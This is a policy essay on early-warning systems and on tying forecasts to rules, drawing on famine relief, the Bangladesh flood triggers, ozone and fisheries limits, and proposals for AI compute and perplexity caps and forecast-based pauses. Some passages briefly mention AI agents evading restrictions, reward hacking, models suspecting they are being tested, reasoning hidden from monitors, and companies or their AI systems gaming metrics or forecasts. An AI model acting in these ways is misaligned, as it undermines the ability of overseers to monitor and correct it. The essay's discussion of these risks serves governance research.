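Ethiopia offers a rough test of the political explanation. Donors responded slowly to a food crisis there in 2000, during its border conflict with Eritrea, but much faster in 2003, when Ethiopia had become an important partner in the US war on terror. Donor officials were presumably no braver in 2003 than in 2000, but they may have learned from the earlier delay, so the comparison is only suggestive.

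A government could have similar reasons to ignore a warning about AI. If its armed forces relied on a company's models, for example, it might be slow to accept that the newest one was dangerous.

### How the United States interrupted the warnings

In early 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid, and FEWS NET's website and data went offline. Its main contract had cost about $64 million the year before, according to Michigan Public (2025). Andrew Natsios, a former head of USAID, compared this with the $15 billion a year that the United States spent on humanitarian aid. The contract cost about 0.4% as much as the aid that FEWS NET helped to direct.

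The suspension lasted six months. When the service returned, Devex reported that its management would move to the State Department. In the summer of 2026 FEWS NET stopped updating its reports on Somalia, and in August it left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen out of a regular brief on where people would need food aid. The United States had cut aid to all three countries. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former USAID official who now leads the charity Refugees International, told NPR that the administration did not want its own system to document the damage. The State Department replied that coverage had always varied with need, access, cost and policy priorities. On 31 August it promised that reporting on the three countries would resume in September. By then FEWS NET had not reported on Gaza since the previous autumn.

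An AI forecasting unit with one dominant sponsor could lose its funding in the same way. Dropping reports on some subjects might do more harm than shutting down completely, because readers would notice a shutdown but may take a missing report to mean that nothing is wrong. The unit should therefore publish a list of the subjects it covers and explain any gap.

Somalia's recent experience also suggests that the old problem persists. ARY News' *Parts of Somalia face famine risk for first time since 2022* (2026) reported in May that aid for April to June had increased significantly but covered only 12% of the people facing crisis levels of hunger or worse.

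### The Bangladesh flood pilot

In anticipatory action, a forecast triggers the release of relief money before a disaster does most of its damage. The participants agree beforehand on the trigger, what each agency will do and where the money will come from. Because their organisations have already made the decision, officials don't have to defend spending money on a disaster that may not happen.

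In June 2020 the UN adopted such a plan for floods on the Jamuna River in northern Bangladesh. The plan, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), set aside $5.34 million from the UN's emergency fund and used a trigger with two stages:

1. Agencies would get ready if forecasters saw a more than 50% chance, ten days ahead, that the river's flow would exceed 100,000 cubic metres a second for three days. A flood of that size comes about once in five years.
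2. They would give out the aid if a five-day forecast put the water more than 0.85 metres above the government's danger level, at 20.35 metres on the local gauge.

The UN's emergency relief chief approved the plan on 26 June. The readiness trigger was reached on 4 July and automatically released money to the agencies, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*. WFP put the sum at $5.2 million. The second trigger followed on 11 July. From 14 July WFP sent 23,434 poor households 4,500 taka each (about $53, or two weeks' food) by mobile phone. On average the money arrived seven days before the flood peaked in the recipients' area. In the severe flood of 2019, cash from the same UN fund had arrived 100 days after the peak.

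In *The Importance of Being Early?*, Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 9,000 households to find out whether the money had helped. WFP had paid through a single company, and some households on its lists received nothing because they had no working account with that company. The researchers compared these households with those that had been paid.

Among households that were not sent the cash, 29% later recalled that an adult had gone a whole day without eating during the flood. The rate was 62% lower, at about 11%, among households that were sent it. Recipients were also more likely to move their livestock to safety (21% against 17%). Three months later, 84% of children in recipient households had eaten at least three meals the previous day, compared with 80% in the other households, and recipients' average life satisfaction was 2.4 on a ten-point scale, against 2.0. But the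 researchers found no significant improvement in adults' diets at that point, and no clear effect on borrowing.

The pilot was not randomised, and families with a working account may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The main results also compare cash with no cash. They show what families gained during months when, judging by 2019, they would otherwise still have been waiting for the money, but not how much better early cash is than the same amount paid later.

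Bangladesh was a favourable place to try this because the river forecasts were good, mobile payments were common, markets worked and the authorities cooperated. In Somalia in 2011, a trigger could have released money in March, but it would not have ended al-Shabaab's ban on WFP or removed the threat of prosecution. Seal and Bailey suggest that agreed triggers could give agencies early funding without a political decision, but they expect donor governments to resist losing the power to decide.

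### When triggers go wrong

The designers of the Bangladesh pilot knew that its trigger would sometimes be wrong. In tests on historical data, it reached both the readiness stage and the second stage in about 40% of cases. In 30% it reached only the readiness stage, and in the rest only the second. Having two stages limited the damage from these errors, because agencies could check their payment lists after the first signal and hold back most of the money until the second.

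Other warnings have led people to take costly precautions against disasters that did not happen. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) describes how farmers in southern Africa planted less because forecasters expected the 1998 El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, to bring drought. The drought did not come, and a public backlash followed. Many people had understood a raised chance of low rainfall as a definite prediction. In the Netherlands, about 200,000 people left their homes in 1995 because of a flood threat, but the dykes held.

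In Malawi, an insurance trigger failed to activate when drought struck in 2016. The government had bought a policy from African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union, that would pay out if a computer model estimated from rainfall data that drought had affected enough people. The model assumed that farmers grew a slow-maturing kind of maize, but many had switched to a faster one that needed rain at different times. The model greatly underestimated the number of people affected as a result, so the policy at first paid nothing. The insurer later corrected the model and paid about $8 million, many months after the government had declared an emergency.

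The southern African forecast may have been sound but unlucky. Malawi's model was wrong and would have kept producing wrong results. *Managing basis risks effectively* (Thompson and Gibbins, 2026) stresses this difference between chance and model error. Users should expect and budget for some bad luck, but they have to find and correct a faulty model. They usually need a long record to tell which problem they have.

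### How likely a disaster must be to justify action

The cost-loss rule gives the probability above which acting is worthwhile. Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss of L, which could be avoided by acting at a cost of C. Acting costs C whether or not the disaster comes, while waiting costs p × L on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C ÷ L.

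Bailey cites estimates for two regions of what a single drought would cost donors if they acted early and if they waited for an emergency. The table shows the results of applying the rule to these estimates and to a made-up example.

| Case | Cost of acting early | Loss avoided | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wajir, Kenya | $85 million | $257 million | 33% |
| Southern Ethiopia | $209 million | $1,614 million | 13% |
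| Made-up example | 2 | 100 | 2% |

The estimates for Kenya and Ethiopia assume that early action would remove the need for an emergency response. If it avoided only half the cost of that response, the thresholds would double to 66% and 26%. But the figures include only financial costs, and including the lives saved would lower the thresholds, perhaps by a lot.

In the made-up example, it makes sense to act on a warning of a 5% chance of disaster. Acting on twenty such warnings costs 40, while ignoring them costs 100 on average. Yet if the forecasts are well calibrated, about nineteen of the twenty warnings will not be followed by a disaster.

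### What false alarms do to trust

Officials who act on 5% warnings should expect to look foolish nineteen times out of twenty, because the disaster will not happen. There is a 36% chance that twenty such warnings will all pass without a disaster (0.95²⁰), leaving the officials with no clear success to point to. They also could not tell from those twenty warnings whether the unit had been unlucky or had exaggerated the risk, which is the usual difficulty with forecasts of rare events.

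Thompson and Gibbins argue that any working warning system will produce some false alarms, and that the term is unhelpful because it implies a mistake. But people who run such systems told them that false alarms and missed disasters erode trust over time. This evidence comes from six interviews and 28 survey responses, which Thompson and Gibbins do not treat as representative, and it doesn't show how quickly trust falls.

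The cost-loss rule can include lost trust. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues add an extra cost for acting in vain, which covers practical tasks, such as returning supplies to a warehouse, and damage to reputation. If this extra cost is D, the threshold rises from C ÷ L to (C + D) ÷ (L + D). In the example with a cost of 2 and a loss of 100, an extra cost of 4 would raise the threshold from 2% to 5.8%, so officials would be right to ignore a 5% warning.

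People often demand much more certainty than that. British emergency responders said that if fewer than 70% of flood alerts proved correct, they could do little more than raise awareness. With a cost of 2 and a loss of 100, a 70% threshold would make sense only if each needless action did about 227 in extra harm, more than twice the loss from the disaster itself. In one British trial, flooding followed 9 of 36 lowest-level alerts. Of the responders who received alerts, 86% called them useful, but only 59% reported acting on the lowest-level ones.

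A forecasting unit could protect its reputation by matching the response to the probability. A 5% warning might lead only to cheap steps that would be useful anyway, such as training staff or checking emergency contacts, while expensive measures would require a 40% warning. The unit should also say beforehand how many warnings it expects not to come true, and report the results in batches. If two of forty 5% warnings came true, a single report on all forty would show that the forecasts were accurate, but thirty-eight separate news stories about false alarms would suggest the opposite.

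Even then, trust may depend on who bears the losses from false alarms. Thompson and Gibbins point out that an insurer can average its gains and losses over many events, while a village experiences one flood at a time. An AI company that repeatedly had to delay a product would bear much of the cost of false alarms, but the whole public would share the benefit of the one correct warning. The company would therefore have a strong incentive to call the forecasters alarmist.

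### What would carry over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is to decide before a warning arrives who will act, with what money and under what legal power. Seal and Bailey's five conditions apply with little change. A monitoring body would need inspectors in place, a right to enter relevant sites, emergency money, people able to test or contain a dangerous system, and legal protection for those who help. With money but no right of entry, it could be as helpless as the relief agencies were in southern Somalia.

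Preparation also makes short-range forecasts more useful. Thompson and Gibbins describe a gap that arises when a response takes longer than the period forecasters can confidently predict. Improving the forecast, accepting less certainty or acting faster can close it. The gap for AI is wide. The UN's advisers thought an emergency response capacity would take 36 months to build, while forecasts of AI capabilities are reasonably dependable for about a year at most. States would therefore have to build the capacity without waiting for a specific warning, and use forecasts to decide when to activate it.

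The triggers are harder to copy. Floods on the Jamuna recur, so analysts could test the trigger on past events. They also learn more each time it is used, as in July 2024, when it released $6.2 million, according to Daily Sun's *UN disburses $6.2M to support vulnerable flood-hit families in Bangladesh* (2024). There is no series of past cases in which AI systems permanently escaped human control, so nobody can check whether a trigger for that event would work. Unlike a river, AI developers can also react to a warning.

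The cost-loss rule is also less useful for such events. If a precaution costs 2 and the possible loss is 100,000, officials should act at any probability above 0.002%. No forecaster can reliably distinguish 0.002% from 0.2%, so the rule would recommend the precaution all the time. This is a reasonable case for permanent low-cost safeguards, but it doesn't help officials decide when to start an emergency response. For a measure that costs 5,000, such as a long halt to training, the threshold would be 5%, and the decision would depend on a probability that experts dispute and nobody can check against a record.

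Like floods, smaller AI incidents such as security breaches and AI agents evading restrictions happen often enough for a unit to build up a record, and states could attach automatic responses to them. Unprecedented dangers may need a committee instead. Thompson and Gibbins describe the Start Fund, a humanitarian fund whose expert committee can release money without a fixed trigger. It has acted ahead of events that are hard to model, including a disease outbreak in Madagascar and a surge of people crossing the border in Costa Rica. Such committees can consider any evidence, but they tend to be slower and less consistent than fixed triggers, and are open to their members' biases.

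A committee could also repeat the delays of 2011. To make this less likely, states could require it to either act or publish its reasons for waiting within perhaps seven days of the unit's warning. Bailey recommended that aid agencies likewise record and justify their decisions, including decisions not to respond.

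## How forecasts could enter the rules

If a committee must respond to a forecast within seven days, either by acting or by publishing its reasons for not acting, it can still reject the forecast but can't ignore it without explanation. States could also link forecasts to rules more loosely, or much more tightly.

| Link | What follows from a forecast | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Background advice | Officials may read it | Any official who ignores it |
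| Duty to respond | Officials must act on it or explain in public why not | The same officials, if they accept the embarrassment |
| Scheduled review | States must meet by a set date and consider changing a limit | States that withhold their agreement |
| Automatic trigger | A limit changes, or a measure starts, without a new decision | Nobody at first, though states may be able to reverse it |

Forecasts can be linked to action more or less closely. The UN Panel's reports serve as background advice. If the British government rejects an OBR forecast, it must tell Parliament why. Under the Bangladesh flood plan, a forecast triggered action automatically. A closer link saves time, but it also makes a wrong forecast more harmful and gives people more reason to pressure the forecasters. The ozone and fisheries regimes have decades of experience with these links.

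### Ozone limits on a schedule

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members must assess the limits at least every four years. Before each assessment, expert panels report to them on the science, the environmental effects, and the cost and availability of substitutes. The scientists also give negotiators projections of how the ozone layer would recover under different limits.

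Members can then tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers by adopting an "adjustment". A state must propose it at least six months before the meeting. If members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every member six months after the official notice, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

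In London in June 1990, the members of the Montreal Protocol used both procedures, adjustment and amendment. The adjustment, which turned a planned 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, took effect in March 1991. The amendment, which added carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, took effect in August 1992. By the end of 1992 the members had agreed on another adjustment, which moved the CFC deadline for developed countries from 2000 to 1996.

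The limits needed revising because the early forecasts were poor. Computer models of the mid-1980s showed gradual ozone loss, and none had predicted the hole over Antarctica that British scientists reported in 1985. Negotiators agreed on the first limits before anyone had firmly established what caused the hole. The treaty still succeeded because they had made the limits easy to tighten.

An AI treaty could copy the adjustment procedure, but not its timetable. The two six-month periods add up to at least a year, and the same amount of training compute produces more ability each year, whereas a tonne of CFCs does about the same damage every year. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a limit that was right when a state proposed it would be three times too loose when it took effect a year later, and it would become 81 times too loose over the four years between assessments.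 Negotiators would therefore have to choose a limit for the date it takes effect, which requires a forecast even if they work quickly.

### Fishing quotas by vote and by formula

Forecasts constrain European fisheries ministers much less. Each year scientists at the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental body, estimate the number of fish of each age in a stock. They calculate how many adults would remain after catches of various sizes, and recommend a catch that fits the agreed management aims. EU ministers then negotiate the legal limits, usually in December.

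From 2001 to 2015 the ministers set about seven in ten limits above the scientific advice, and the average excess was about 20%, according to Griffin Carpenter and colleagues in *Marine Policy* (2016). Each minister faced a fishing industry that wanted more fish that year, while all fleets would share the losses from a smaller stock later. The ministers also negotiated in private, so voters could not easily see who had asked for more. A 2013 EU law required them to end overfishing by 2020, and they missed the deadline for some stocks.

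The ministers were sometimes right to doubt the advice. For 2019, ICES at first recommended a catch of about 318,000 tonnes of north-east Atlantic mackerel, but the EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands set a limit of about 653,000 tonnes. In spring 2019, ICES corrected its assessment and raised the recommendation to about 770,000 tonnes. A rule that automatically set the limit at the recommended catch would have closed much of the fishery because of a faulty estimate.

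The commission that manages southern bluefin tuna, a valuable fish that several countries catch, has an arrangement close to an automatic trigger. In 2011 it adopted a formula that calculated a new limit on the total catch every three years, using catch rates in the Japanese fishery and aerial surveys of young fish. No single revision could change the limit by more than 3,000 tonnes.

Scientists had tested candidate formulas on many computer models of the stock to choose one, each model with different assumptions about growth, breeding and errors in the data. They tuned the formula to give the 70% chance members wanted of the stock recovering to a fifth of its unfished size by 2035. Because the formula worked tolerably well in most of the models, members could accept it even if they disagreed about which model was right. In 2019 they adopted a new formula with a higher target and better data,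 including data from genetic tagging.

The stock grew from about 5% of its unfished size in 2011 to about 23% by the 2023 assessment, and the catch limit rose from 9,449 to 20,647 tonnes. The formula was only partly responsible, because members had already cut quotas by ordinary votes and acted against unreported catches. But when the data allowed a larger catch, members got one without a long dispute, which probably made the formula easier to accept. Each year scientists check whether the data have moved outside the range they simulated, and if so, they can advise the commission to depart from the formula. An AI rule would need a similar exception for surprises.

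### Limits in the AI drafts and in European law

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of a finished model that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. Runs within those limits but above 10²² FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

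A technical body would update these limits and could test new models in secret to do so. In an emergency, its head could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and either could also veto an ordinary update. All members would review the treaty every three years. This arrangement would be much faster than the ozone procedure as long as both powers wanted the same change.

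In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they consider a limit that is too high far more harmful than one that is too low. Several good models are already just above the ban threshold, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They concede that by the time any agreement takes effect, better algorithms and data will make a model at the limit more capable, perhaps much more so.

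Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a simpler treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023). States would ban the development of AI systems above an agreed level of compute, prepare emergency plans, and negotiate an agency to enforce the ban. The cap would take effect before the agency existed, so states would need another way to revise it if negotiations took several years.

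The EU's AI Act, which is in force, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, though its developer may argue otherwise. The Act places extra duties on developers of such models but doesn't ban the models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, so companies already have to forecast their own training compute.

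The Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers given in the law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object and can extend that by another three. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. An alert about a model's risks must concern a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, so a forecast about models not yet built would probably not qualify. Even a valid alert doesn't oblige the Commission to designate the model.

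A forecaster could not say in advance whether the EU threshold should rise or fall. The Act is meant to cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute, which favors lowering the threshold. But leading developers also use four to six times more compute each year, so a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP may fall behind the most advanced ones, and that is a reason to raise it. The Commission would need a forecast of both trends.

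Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, have the same difficulty with a higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for frontier models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train, and many took far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June.

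### How fast a compute limit goes out of date

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor r each year, a limit L must fall to L ÷ rᵗ after t years to keep the same abilities out of reach. The table applies this formula to MIRI's proposed ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column shows how long sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would take to reach the two-year limit, assuming each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40% of that capacity. MIRI's draft would allow clusters of at most sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities.

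| Yearly fall in compute needed | Limit after one year | Limit after two years | Time until the limit reaches 10²² | Sixteen chips reach the two-year limit in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 6.6 years | 15 months |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4.2 years | 7 months |
| 5-fold | 2 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²² | 2.9 years | 10 weeks |

At the original limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the sixteen chips would need about five years, so inspectors could safely leave small clusters alone. After two years of fivefold annual progress, a university laboratory could break the ban in ten weeks with equipment that no inspector monitors. Lowering the compute limit therefore helps little unless states also monitor smaller clusters. Each reduction would cover more owners and cost more to enforce, and at some point states could no longer contain the risk by limiting compute.

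The best-known estimate of the true rate is in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. After two years, the limit should be about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP by the central estimate, but the 95% range gives anything from 3.6 × 10²² to 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

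Their data end in 2023, and progress may have sped up since. According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks that better algorithms now drive most of the growth in capability. He also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. Kaplan is well informed but has a stake in the matter, and he doesn't give a yearly rate.

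Epoch AI separates the two causes of progress by comparing a trend in measured capability with data on the compute each model used. A forecasting unit could repeat this calculation every few months, but it would need compute figures that most leading developers no longer publish. Supplying those figures is one of the clearest ways inspectors' records would improve a forecast that the rules depend on.

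A treaty would also change how fast the compute requirement falls. MIRI's draft restricts research that would greatly reduce the compute needed for training, so the requirement ought to fall more slowly. The unit could not extend the old trend, and it would have to allow for researchers who broke the rules or had kept a discovery secret. It could publish one rate that assumes the research restrictions work and another that assumes they partly fail.

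States could adjust the compute limit by formula, as they do with some tuna quotas. Every six months, the technical body would measure how much compute the best known methods need to reach a fixed set of test scores, and lower the limit by the same proportion. For example, if the methods needed 40% less compute than six months earlier, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 6 × 10²³. No single revision could cut the limit to less than a third of its previous level. The new limit would take effect unless both the United States and China voted to block it, whereas under MIRI's draft either could block a change alone.

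In this formula, the unit's forecast would cover only the months between the measurement and the next revision, so an error could not build up for long. If officials assumed a threefold annual rate and the true rate was fivefold, the limit would be 1.3 times too loose after six months, compared with 2.8 times after two years without a new measurement. The body would still have to measure progress on fairly small models, so it could miss gains from methods that help only large ones.

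### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

If total compute is becoming a poor guide to a model's ability, states might limit something closer to ability itself. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, and he published OpenAI's figures as a start (Pachocki, 2026).

Companies would agree not to train a model below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower loss means better predictions. It is the logarithm of perplexity, and researchers often use it instead. If a model typically gives the next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. A better model might give one in three, for a perplexity of 3. Developers measure loss after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training,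 in which a model learns from a vast body of text.

A week later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI officially endorsed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. But OpenAI did not propose a figure for it, or say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

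Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but gives three objections to using it as a limit. One is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. The figures below, reported by 机器之心, compare four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

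| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more useful.

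In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a perplexity cap would miss. Among open-weight models that reason at length before answering, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If this holds for the leading companies, and Ivanov is not certain it does, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It could slow progress less, because companies would put more effort into the stages the cap didn't cover.

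Kaplan also objects that companies could easily make the figure look worse than it is. For instance, a developer might change how it ends pretraining and lose almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones, and some changes would also have legitimate uses. A company that wanted a worse capability score, by contrast, would have to sell a worse product or lie to the testers.

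Kaplan's last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. A badly designed reward can teach a model to maximise its score by any means. Anthropic compared four models that went through the same later training. In automated audits, the model with the weakest pretraining scored 3.19 for misbehaviour and the one with the strongest scored 2.67 (lower is better). Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the model with the strongest pretraining was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that stronger pretraining lets a model do more of its reasoning where monitors can't read it.

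Larsen and colleagues accept several of these problems but still favour a cap, provided that an independent third party judges compliance. They argue that any slowdown gives people more time, and that the companies could fix the standard later. Their largest concern is that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them. If someone then broke or relaxed the rule, progress could jump almost to where it would have been without the cap. A forecasting unit would therefore have to estimate the stock of unused methods as well as monitor the cap.

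Kaplan would keep loss as an early indicator and add capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how far AI speeds up its own development. A legal limit could apply to measured capability, which is harder to disguise than loss. Testers can measure capability only after most of the training is over, but loss is available earlier and helps predict how capable the finished model will be. The unit could use loss to forecast which models will reach the limit, so that inspectors arrive before companies start using them.

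### Acting before the ability appears

Most companies' safety frameworks use what Holden Karnofsky, in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, called if-then commitments. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay its work if they are missing. For example, if a model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, the developer must be able to stop thieves from copying it and users from misusing it.

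The great advantage of a commitment that imposes no burden until a dangerous ability appears is that someone who expects dangerous AI next year and someone who expects it in 2060 can both accept it. A test result is also better evidence in a dispute than a probability, although companies do argue about tests. Anthropic, for example, rewrote its weapons threshold in May 2026 after a model had met the literal wording.

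Abaluck objects that such commitments can come too late. Testers may look for the wrong ability, or a model may already have passed a dangerous point by the time it shows the ability they look for. His alternative, published in June 2026, is to regulate on the forecast:

1. A government or outside agency runs several AI forecasters, built on different companies' models. They can read the code, training records and research notes of every leading developer, but can't change anything.
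2. Each one independently estimates the probability of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developers carry on as planned.
3. If the combined figure passes a set level, the developers must pause work on new frontier models while human auditors investigate.
4. Work resumes when the forecast risk of resuming has stayed low enough for a fixed period.

Because the forecasters would see all the companies' secrets, they would work on sealed computers and release only probabilities, with their reasoning stored securely for regulators. Companies would not know which AI models were judging them, so it would be harder for a company or one of its own AI systems to arrange a favourable forecast. A company that hid information from the forecasters could lose its permission to train models. The agency would also have to show that its AI forecasters predicted as well as skilled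 people before anyone relied on them.

Unlike many proposals to halt AI, the pause includes a way for companies to restart. To do so, a company must lower the risk, for example by changing its security or its plans. Under an if-then commitment, by contrast, a developer can meet the condition by adding the promised protections, whether or not they work.

Abaluck wants each forecast to be as precise as a contract on a betting market. The worked example is conditional on OpenAI releasing an imaginary GPT-7 for general use before 1 June 2028 without certain added protections, such as identity checks for high-risk biology questions. The event to be forecast is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people worldwide by 1 June 2029, with GPT-7 as a necessary or substantial contributing cause. Most of these terms are clear, but experts could argue for years about what counts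 as "substantial".

The largest gap is the level of risk that would start a pause. Abaluck says only that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would plainly demand action, and leaves the rest for later work. The method of combining risks matters just as much. One option Abaluck mentions is to use the highest single figure. If five independent disasters each had a 6% chance, the highest figure would be 6% and a pause rule set at 10% would not take effect, even though the chance of at least one disaster would be about 27%.

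### Speed limits

Economic theory offers one way to choose the level. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that expands a technology that may turn out good or harmful. People learn which it is partly by expanding it and partly by waiting. Expansion is irreversible, and waiting delays the benefits. The company may know more than the regulator, and is more willing to take risks because it keeps more of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

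In the paper's solution, the regulator uses only its own information to work out how far it would expand the technology by each date if it were in charge, and makes that level a cap. The company can choose any level of expansion below the cap without a tax or penalty. The regulator recalculates the cap as evidence comes in, but never requires the company to undo what it has already done.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule in their model guarantees society a better worst-case result. If the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than to choose the path itself. If the company knows more and stays below the cap, it has good reason to wait, and its caution benefits society too. Of the rules with that guarantee, this is also the only one the regulator would still want to keep at every later date. That matters for a treaty because companies won't take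 a limit seriously if they expect governments to abandon it.

Suppose the next step in AI development would bring society a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a harm of 100 if it is dangerous. The expected benefit and harm are equal when the probability of danger is 10 ÷ 110, or about 9%. If the unit's forecast is 12%, the cap stays where it is. If a year of research lowers the forecast to 5%, the cap rises. The regulator might keep the cap in place even at a forecast of 8%, because the step can't be undone and a little more waiting could reveal whether it is safe. This resembles the cost-loss rule for disaster relief, but it also counts the value of waiting for more information.

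Abaluck cites this work and argues that speed limits should be based on conditional forecasts. But the model assumes conditions that an international body would lack. It has one company and one regulator, who start with the same estimate of the danger, and the regulator can see the scale of the technology and enforce the cap perfectly. Two rival states would start with different estimates and set different caps, and each would fear that the other was cheating.

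The cap might also slow work that makes AI safer. *Technology Speed Limits* allows for the possibility that the danger falls with time, for example because safety research advances. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes that producing safety knowledge requires the same compute that advances the frontier, and that the productivity of safety research is unknown. If those assumptions are realistic, a forecaster can't estimate the benefit of a pause without also forecasting what researchers would achieve during it.

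### Whether a disputed probability can carry legal force

If a treaty required a pause when the risk of disaster exceeded 10%, and the unit put the risk at 12% while a company insisted it was 3%, no court could work out who was right. There is no record against which to check forecasts of unprecedented disasters, and good forecasters disagree about them by more than a factor of four.

If the treaty were carefully worded, the legal condition would be that the authorised unit had published a figure above 10% after following a written procedure. A court could then rule without settling the true probability. Judges could check who made the forecast, what information they had, whether anyone improperly influenced them and whether they followed the rules for combining estimates. Similarly, under the EU's threshold, the developer of a model that passes 10²⁵ FLOP must argue that the model isn't dangerous,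 even though passing the threshold doesn't prove that it is.

The tuna countries have had this kind of dispute. In 1999 Australia and New Zealand took Japan to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea over extra catches that Japan called experimental. The two sides disagreed about how likely the stock was to recover. The judges said they could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence, but ordered all three countries to keep to their last agreed quotas in the meantime. A year later another tribunal decided it had no jurisdiction and lifted the order.

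The countries made more lasting progress when they stopped arguing over the probability each year and designed a formula around it. They still had to choose a 70% chance of recovery, but after that the quota depended on catch rates and surveys that all of them could see. An AI treaty could use a similar formula for limits on compute, where measurements are frequent. The approach would not work for a catastrophe that has never happened, because nobody can simulate it with any confidence.

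Random variation in the forecasts would also be a problem. Suppose the true risk stays at 8%, and each weekly forecast has an independent error of typically 1.5 percentage points. The forecast would then exceed 10% about one week in eleven, and a rule that paused work after a single such week would almost certainly cause at least one needless pause in a year. Requiring three such weeks in a row would reduce that chance to below 4%, though the improvement would be smaller in practice because real errors persist from week to week. Abaluck already requires a steady low forecast before work resumes, and a pause should usually require a steady high one.

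A disputed probability can reasonably have legal force if the consequences are minor or brief. The unit's forecast alone could be enough to require a company to admit inspectors, hand over records or delay a release for a week, or to require states to meet. It might also trigger a thirty-day pause, the period MIRI's draft allows for an emergency change. The pause would end unless states voted to extend it after seeing the auditors' findings. An indefinite ban should require more than a forecast, such as a failed safety test or a vote, because companies and governments would soon stop obeying a ban based on a number that nobody can check.

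Abaluck could fairly reply that this brings back the delay his proposal was meant to avoid. If the danger is real and states are slow, a thirty-day pause may not be long enough. But a longer automatic pause would give every government with a large AI industry a reason to control the unit or leave the treaty, and either would remove the protection the forecast was meant to provide.

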